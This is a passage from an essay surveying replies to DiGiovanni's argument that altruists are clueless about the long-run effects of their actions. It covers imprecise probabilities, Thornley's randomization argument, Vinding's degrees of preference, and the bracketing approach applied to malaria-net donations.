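DiGiovanni replies in his second essay that we can learn little from the forecasting record about the value of actions across the cosmos. The length of a war depends on social forces that forecasters know fairly well, but the long-run effects of an AI regulation may depend on mechanisms that nobody has thought of. Skilled forecasters also disagree about the risk from AI by several orders of magnitude, even after long debate, which he would not expect if their intuitions captured the main mechanisms. And an estimate of expected value combines many judgments,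 so modest imprecision in each can add up.

He accepts that the record is some evidence. But the altruist also has reasons to think that her intuitions about the far future track other things, such as the interests of her social circle, and she does not know how to weigh these reasons against the record. Her best guess then adds one more piece of evidence to a comparison that was already unclear, and she remains undecided, just as the conservationist did when a small bonus was added for releasing the moth.

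*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* objects more broadly that difficult questions do not justify settling on complete cluelessness before further inquiry. Another objection is that the evidence may support a precise probability even if nobody can describe a procedure for finding it. DiGiovanni says that his argument does not require such a procedure. When he compares one precise probability with another in a real case, and counts even intuitions that are hard to put into words, the balance of reasons does not seem to him to favour either. This is his impression of the evidence, and people who feel that the evidence favours one of them will not share it.

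Other defences try to find actions that would be good however the unknowns turn out. DiGiovanni thinks one of the strongest in theory is to focus on lock-in, meaning events that fix the course of the future. The effects of such an event will last, and if it is only a few years away, the altruist has less to foresee before it happens. Greaves and MacAskill claim that, on every probability assignment in any reasonable set, reducing AI risk saves more than 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks this badly understates the ways such work can backfire. A short timescale does not help much if the intervening years contain unprecedented changes, and the altruist still needs to know which future is better and which one her work makes more likely.

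She could instead build capacity by leaving better options to successors who will know more. DiGiovanni distinguishes conspicuous efforts, such as building a movement or gaining influence over AI development, from quieter ones, such as saving money or doing research and sharing it selectively. Conspicuous efforts raise the same problems as lock-in. For example, helping the United States win a race to advanced AI might strengthen liberal democratic values but also make misaligned AI more likely.

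His case against the quiet efforts relies on smaller side effects. If the altruist saves her money, others may follow her example and miss an urgent opportunity. If she spends her free time on research, it may change which strategies she thinks of later and lead her to a worse one. These harms seem far-fetched, but he replies that the benefits are speculative too. A critic has argued that unawareness should count in favour of building capacity, since much of the value of capacity lies in being able to act on considerations that nobody has thought of yet. DiGiovanni wants to see this argument developed further, and says that it would not help if unintended effects still dominate the result. His reply seems weakest here, because the altruist can choose the quietest version of the strategy, and he offers only a general reason to think that the remaining side effects are large enough to matter.

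Past success might be another guide. Brian Tomasik imagines an altruist in 1800 who promotes world peace, philosophical reflection and wisdom, and suggests that this may have been close to the best the altruist could do. DiGiovanni mostly agrees when it comes to human welfare over the next two centuries, since that depended on social and economic forces acting on human beings. The record is less reassuring if we count farmed animals, because stable civilizations also built factory farms. Space settlement by superintelligent AI would differ even more from the conditions behind that past success.

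Paul Christiano argues, without relying on the historical record, that strategies based on simple arguments should do better. An argument with many steps can go wrong at more points, so the effects it predicts are less likely. DiGiovanni agrees that each complex effect is less likely, but adds that there may be very many of them. Suppose a simple effect worth 10 has a probability of 0.9, while 1,000 complex effects each have a probability of 0.01 and a value of either 10 or −10. The simple effect contributes 9, and the complex ones together contribute anything from −100 to 100. To ignore the complex effects, the altruist would need a reason to think that they roughly balance or that their combined probability is small.

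### Where a comparison becomes arbitrary

Richard Ngo objects that people cannot model all the consequences of simple choices either, yet they are presumably not clueless about those. Michael Dickens develops this objection in an essay for the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026). He is confident that his sandwich will not kill him, but he cannot measure a danger that is missing from his model, so he cannot prove that the unknowns about sandwiches are small. If he may assume without proof that they are, he sees no reason why an altruist may not make a similar assumption about the far future. He places dice, geopolitics and the far future on a single scale of predictability and asks what would justify a cutoff on it.

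DiGiovanni replies that the difference is one of degree. People understand how sandwiches affect the body, and they have eaten a great many without disaster. They have no such understanding or track record for effects on everyone over the whole future, where past discoveries have repeatedly changed whether an action seemed good or bad. DiGiovanni draws the line where judging an action starts to depend on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the missing details. Unlike eating the sandwich, working on AI control is not the better option under every reasonable way of filling them in.

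This is a good answer to the demand for a difference in kind. In the moth case, the range of probabilities for a pest was enough to settle whether the conservationist had to release the moth or could either release it or not. Even if the boundary between such cases is vague, some of them can still be clear.

Dickens is right that any estimate of how much we have missed has to extrapolate from what we know. DiGiovanni does this himself when he infers from past surprises that more are coming. But the evidence can support the conclusion that we are missing important considerations without supporting any conclusion about which action they favour, so he can rely on induction for the first conclusion and not the second.

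In *The Train to Arbitraryland*, Buhler (2026) directs the objection at the scope of the empirical premise. His story follows a train towards a country where people's c-preferences are no more justified than the opposite ones, and passengers try to get off before the border. The early stations are unrealistically clear choices, such as not pressing a button that is certain to cause human extinction and, at the next station, stopping a superintelligent AI that is trying to kill everyone. Later stations involve bioengineers, then the leaders of nuclear states, then a single president. The first station that may be a realistic choice is trying to persuade the US government to take the risk of nuclear extinction more seriously.

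The chance of backfiring grows along the way. An attack that humanity survives might leave it better prepared for the next one. That benefit hardly matters when the attacker is a superintelligent AI that would almost certainly succeed, but it matters more when many people would probably survive. A campaign about nuclear weapons could also draw attention away from AI or make rival states more suspicious.

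Buhler distinguishes unconditional cluelessness, the view that nobody could c-prefer any action even in an imaginary case, from expansive cluelessness, the view that people today cannot do so in nearly all situations they may face. The button case is easy partly because its description already includes the outcome, and it is a counterexample only to the unconditional view, which DiGiovanni does not hold. He says he would probably not be clueless in Elliott Thornley's artificial example about being trapped in a box, though he cannot think of a real case like it.

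Buhler does not identify a realistic action that passes the test either, but his story shows that the expansive view, as a claim about any two available actions, needs more support than a few worked interventions. DiGiovanni relies on general arguments about the catch-all and coarse outcomes, and thinks that anyone who proposes an exception carries a heavy burden of proof. Those arguments make it reasonable to doubt a proposed comparison, but they do not establish how wide the range will be for every pair. The expansive view is therefore less secure than DiGiovanni's case against particular interventions such as AI control.

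### Norms that do not depend on total consequences

If DiGiovanni is right, the altruist has no impartial reason to prefer either working on AI control or living a normal life. She might still carry on with whatever looked best before she heard the argument, reasoning that this is the right choice if the argument is wrong and loses her nothing if it is right. DiGiovanni replies that incomparability does not make an action's expected impact zero, so a small chance that the argument is wrong is not enough to decide between the options. The altruist may also have something to lose, because other values still bear on her choice.

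The values DiGiovanni mentions include honesty, integrity, compassion and care for the people she loves. None of them has to rest on calculating effects across the cosmos. She can keep a promise because she made it, or help a friend because they are friends, without knowing what will follow in a million years. DiGiovanni thinks it is reasonable to set the impartial consequences aside and decide on such grounds, an approach he takes up in *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (2025). He does not claim that these values settle how she should spend her career, and he says he does not know what she should do beyond honouring them.

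## Cases from the replies: bets on an unknown and donations for malaria nets

In August 2026 the EA Forum held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. It drew 76 essays, and those by Dickens and Buhler made the shortlist (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*). The judges were Andreas Mogensen, DiGiovanni and his colleague Jesse Clifton. They gave first prize to Elliott Thornley and joint second prizes to Magnus Vinding and to an author writing as Impartial Partially. No essay significantly changed the judges' minds, so they did not award the "outlier prize" of up to $50,000, which remains open.

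All three winners work with imprecise probabilities and ask what an altruist can still conclude from them.

### Bets on an unknown

Thornley imagines a person so clueless about a proposition X that her representor contains some probability functions that give X a probability below 0.01 and others that give it a probability above 0.99. She can take a bet that saves 100 lives if X is true, take a bet that saves 100 lives if X is false, or save one life for sure. The table shows the expected number of lives saved by each option, and by a coin flip between the two bets, at three probabilities of X.

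| Probability of X | 100 lives if X is true | 100 lives if X is false | 1 life for sure | Coin flip between the bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 99.5 | 1 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 0.995 | 99.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 50 |

Without the coin, the maximality rule permits the sure option, because neither bet beats it on every function. But on every function, at least one of the bets saves 50 lives or more in expectation. Thornley calls an option nowhere-optimal if it is not the best option on any function in the representor.

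He uses the case to argue against DiGiovanni's normative premise. If the options differ only in their consequences, it seems wrong to save one life for sure. This suggests that the person is justified in c-preferring at least one of the bets, even though she cannot expect her idealized self to rank that bet above the sure option.

Someone who does not share this intuition can keep the premise, but Thornley has another argument that grants it. If *p* is the probability of X, flipping a fair coin to choose between the bets saves

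½ × 100*p* + ½ × 100(1 − *p*) = 50

lives in expectation, whatever *p* is. The coin flip therefore beats the sure option on every function, and DiGiovanni's own standard justifies preferring it.

The half release of the moth is also nowhere-optimal. It is worth 27 − 282*p*, where *p* is the probability of a pest. A coin flip between releasing the moth everywhere and carrying on as before is worth 32 − 282*p*, which is 5 more for any value of *p*.

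Thornley generalizes the point with a result he credits to a 1984 paper by the economist David Pearce. If an action is nowhere-optimal, some way of randomizing over the available actions has a higher expected value than that action does on every function. The result requires a finite number of actions, or something close to it, and a representor that includes its boundary and every weighted average of its members.

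A game shows why this holds. The altruist picks an action, an opponent picks a function from the representor, and her score is how much better her action does on that function than the nowhere-optimal action. If the opponent moves first, she can reply with an action that scores above zero, because the nowhere-optimal action is never the best. The minimax theorem implies that she can guarantee an equally good score when she moves first, provided she may randomize. The mixture of actions that guarantees this score therefore beats the nowhere-optimal action on every function.

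Conversely, if an action is the single best one on some function, no other action or mixture can beat it on every function. They all do worse on that function, because a mixture's value is an average of the values of its parts. For example, if the sure option saved 60 lives, it would be the single best option whenever *p* was between 0.4 and 0.6, and the coin flip would be worse than the sure option for every value of *p*.

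Thornley concludes that it is wrong for a person to choose an action that is optimal on none of her probability functions, and permissible to choose one that is the single best on at least one of them. She can find a permissible action by maximizing expected value on the probabilities she would give if forced to name numbers. Thornley remarked that this takes clueless people almost back to where they began, but later conceded that he may have overstated it. His rule lets a clueless person use a different function for each decision, whereas someone with precise probabilities has to use the same one every time.

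The rule also does not rank the actions it permits. If working on AI control is best on some functions and living a normal life is best on others, the altruist may do either, as DiGiovanni already held. Thornley's argument therefore counts against the claim that no c-preference is ever justified, but it helps with real decisions only if people can recognize actions that are best on none of the functions.

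### Recognizing an option that is never best

Thornley's real-world example is a $5 donation to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. The donor could also give $4.99 or $5.01. To think $5 is the best of the three amounts, she would have to believe in something like a threshold that $4.99 misses and $5.01 needlessly exceeds. She could hardly arrive at that belief by reflecting on the evidence she already has, so Thornley concludes that the donation is nowhere-optimal.

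A commenter found a gap in this test. For an action to be nowhere-optimal, every function must rank it strictly below some alternative, but Thornley argues only that $5 is not strictly better than both of its neighbours. If a cent makes no difference, the three donations are equally good and $5 may be tied for best.

This gap is hard to close for someone as clueless as DiGiovanni's altruist. Extra money for the foundation may do good on some functions in her representor and harm on others. If so, and if the representor contains all the weighted averages of its functions, it contains one on which a little more or less money makes no difference. Neither $4.99 nor $5.01 beats $5 on that function. Some quite different action might, but this comparison does not establish that.

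Clifton worries that the test excludes too much. Real policies can vary in many ways, so a similar argument might cast doubt on any of them. Thornley replies that extreme actions are the easiest to defend. A person who gives away all her money may have reason to think this better than giving slightly less, and she cannot give more. But he concedes that she could also have given it a millisecond earlier or later, and that she could not work out the exact moment to give however long she reflected. If her options are divided this finely, she may be unable to avoid acting impermissibly, though Thornley thinks this is at least more forgivable when it results from cognitive limits.

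Even if she knows that a better mixture exists, she may not know which one it is. Another commenter doubts that an alternative the person does not have in mind can make an option impermissible. Thornley replies with a case in which you are choosing between A and B and remember that you once thought of a third option that was better than B on every function, but you have forgotten what it was. He thinks it would be wrong to choose B. The commenter shares the intuition but distrusts it, because it treats something you cannot choose as one of your options. This dispute is about unawareness of options, whereas DiGiovanni's argument is about unawareness of outcomes.

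Clifton also doubts that anyone has to prefer the coin flip to saving one life for sure. If the coin lands on heads, the person holds the bet that X is true, which she doesn't prefer to saving the one life. She knows beforehand that her preference will disappear however the coin lands. Thornley agrees that the required preference is somewhat implausible, and points out a stranger consequence. Suppose she can save either 10 lives or 9 for sure. A lottery with a 60% chance of saving the 9 lives and a 20% chance of each bet saves 25.4 lives in expectation, so she must prefer it to the sure 10, even though she doesn't prefer the 9 lives or either bet to the sure 10.

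To avoid this, Clifton suggests enlarging the representor so that her present expectations match the ones she expects to have after the toss. Some of the added functions would make X almost certainly false if the coin lands on heads and almost certainly true if it lands on tails. On those functions she would nearly always end up with the losing bet, so the coin flip could save less than one life. Thornley objects that no reflection could lead her to believe in such a link between a fair coin and X. Clifton responds that the added functions could describe how she should choose rather than what she believes. Defending the sure option this way would mean giving up the idea that an action is better whenever it is better on every function she takes seriously.

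Clifton remains unmoved mainly because being best on one function is very weak support for an action. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one function and terrible on another, which favours leaving to campaign for a pause in AI development. He does not want such weak support to override other moral views. Thornley accepts that an action can be impermissible on impartial consequences alone and still be permissible overall, just as a person may decline to push someone in front of a trolley to save five others. This concession does not change the formal result, but it removes much of its practical force.

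### Degrees of preference

Vinding rejects the maximality rule itself. He imagines beings who face a lifetime of torture, and an intervention whose expected effect ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing all of it. Under maximality, intervening and not intervening are incomparable, but a minute piece of evidence that ruled out the extra nanosecond would make intervening strictly better. Vinding finds it implausible that such weak evidence should matter so much when all the earlier evidence made no difference.

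He proposes that preferences come in degrees. If one option is better on every function, the preference for it is complete and scores 1. Otherwise, one simple measure of how far A is preferable to B is

(midpoint of A's range − midpoint of B's range) / (half the width of A's range + half the width of B's range)

In the simpler AI example, an intervention changed the expected value by anything from −0.15 to 3.4. The midpoint is 1.625 and half the width is 1.775. Doing nothing has a fixed value of 0, so the score is 1.625 / 1.775, or about 0.92. Maximality gives no verdict in this case. The score depends only on the ends of the range and is not a probability. It would rise smoothly to 1 as the worst case rose to 0.

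Mogensen takes Vinding's objections to maximality seriously, but he is unsure what the degrees mean. The rule is for deciding whether to prefer A to B, which seems to be a yes-or-no question.

Clifton objects that the score can change sign when the same background value is added to both options. Vinding gives an example with four probability functions:

| | Expected values on the four functions | Midpoint of the range |
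|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1, −1, −1 | 0 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, −2 | −1 |
| A plus background | 0, −2, 0, 0 | −1 |
| B plus background | −1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 |

The background is worth −1, −1, 1 and 1 on the four functions whichever option the person chooses. A is preferable to degree 0.5 when the background is left out, but B is preferable to the same degree when it is included. Vinding replies that this can happen only where maximality ranks neither option above the other, and that a comparison of expected totals may reasonably depend on the background. That dependence is hard to accept for an impartial altruist, because her background includes everything in the universe that she cannot affect. Clifton prefers to compare A and B by the midpoint of the differences between them, which the background doesn't change. In this example the differences run from −1 to 1, so the midpoint is 0 and neither option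 is preferable. But this method can rank one option above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first.

Clifton and DiGiovanni also doubt that the ends of real ranges are definite enough to produce a useful score. DiGiovanni sees no reason to think that the best case for an action is further from zero than the worst case. In his AI control example, the score is about −0.36, −0.80 or 0.54, depending on which of the three pairs of estimates in the earlier table is used as the ends of the range. Vinding answers that the scores can be vague too, and that they still leave far fewer cases undecided than maximality does. He suggests concentrating on comparisons between sharply different strategies, such as careful research into what to do and whatever looks worst. This lowers the standard a comparison has to meet, but the altruist still needs evidence about where the ranges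 lie.

### Donations for malaria nets

Suppose a donation for malaria nets saves one life for certain, and its indirect effects are worth anything from −1,000 to 1,000 lives. The total runs from −999 to 1,001, so Vinding's score is only 0.001. Many people feel that the life saved should count for more, because the indirect effects give them no reason for or against donating.

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) develops this intuition into a theory of choice. Bracketing means setting aside the consequences one is clueless about and basing the decision on the rest. It is an alternative to maximizing total expected value, not a shortcut for estimating it.

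In an example they take from Mogensen, a donor chooses between the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for nets, and the Make-A-Wish Foundation. She is clueless about the total effects of both, but she knows that nets are better for the children who would otherwise catch malaria and that the wish is better for one sick child. Kollin and colleagues describe two ways to proceed:

- **Bottom-up bracketing** considers each person separately. The donor sets aside everyone for whom she cannot tell which option is better, and adds up the effects on the people who remain.
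- **Top-down bracketing** considers groups. She looks for the largest groups for which she can compare the total effects, meaning groups that she cannot extend without becoming clueless. She prefers an option if it is better for all of these groups.

Both methods favour the nets if she is clueless about everyone except the malaria victims and the sick child, and if adding anyone else would make her clueless about the total. The methods give different results in a case with three people and an event E whose probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

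| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, if E happens | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| A, if E does not happen | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| B, if E happens | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| B, if E does not happen | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Person 1 is better off under A. Person 2 is better off under A only if the probability of E is above two thirds, and person 3 only if it is below one third, so the bottom-up method leaves both out and recommends A. The top-down method recommends B, because the group's total is 20 under B and 11 under A whatever happens. Kollin and colleagues favour the top-down method because the bottom-up one can recommend an option whose total is certain to be lower.

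Impartial Partially defends the bottom-up method by arguing that altruistic reasons come from individual people. Person 1 could complain if the donor chose B. Given what the donor knows, neither of the others could complain about either choice. The essay supports this with an example of infinitely many people, one at each whole-number level of welfare. If everyone gains 100 units, everyone is better off, but there is still exactly one person at each level, so a comparison that ignores who is who shows no improvement.

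The infinite case is a good reason to keep track of individuals. It is a weaker reason to choose A in the three-person case, where the totals are finite and the donor knows that B will produce more welfare. Someone who wants the greatest total has no reason to give up 9 units just because she cannot tell who would receive them.

Mogensen questions whether the individual comparisons favour A at all. We can use the name "Twiggy" for whoever would get 20 if the donor chose B. Twiggy is person 3 if E happens and person 2 if it does not, and gets nothing under A either way. If we identify people this way, Twiggy has a much stronger complaint against A than person 1 has against B.

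The question of who counts as the same person also arises with real donations, because nearly any action changes who is born later. Clifton considers people who will exist only if a donor buys malaria nets. If not existing counts as zero welfare, the happy ones are all better off if she buys the nets. But other happy people will exist only if she does not, and she cannot tell how the two groups compare, so she is clueless again even after bracketing. Impartial Partially replies that a good theory should give no verdict when people have real interests on both sides and nobody can weigh them. This defence is consistent, but it means the theory no longer gives the promised guidance about malaria nets.

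Clifton suggests dividing consequences by regions of space and time. A distant region might contain one happy person if the donor buys the nets and a different happy person if she does not. She cannot tell which option is better for that region, so she can set it aside. Dividing consequences this way makes bracketing more likely to favor the nets, but Clifton concedes that regions do not seem to matter morally, whereas people do. DiGiovanni prefers to divide lives into moments, and he expects even the best-motivated versions of bracketing to give little guidance.

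Kollin and colleagues acknowledge that, under either method, bracketing can rank A above B, B above C and C above A, because the donor sets aside different people in each comparison. For a series of choices, they propose comparing whole plans instead of single steps, and they show that this prevents her from trading her way to a worse position than she started in. They also argue that bracketing favours near-term causes over attempts to improve the far future, but this conclusion depends on dividing consequences in a way that leaves out the far future.

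DiGiovanni's suggestion that the altruist fall back on her other values applies the same idea to moral views instead of people. Suppose someone gives a weight of 0.9 to impartial altruism and 0.1 to following her conscience, and impartial altruism leaves her clueless about whether to kick a puppy. If she averages the two views, the enormous range of possible long-run effects makes the average indeterminate as well. If she sets impartial altruism aside because it gives no answer, she can follow her conscience and not kick the puppy. A donor could likewise choose malaria nets because ordinary morality favours saving a child's life, but her reason would not be that they do the most good for everyone.
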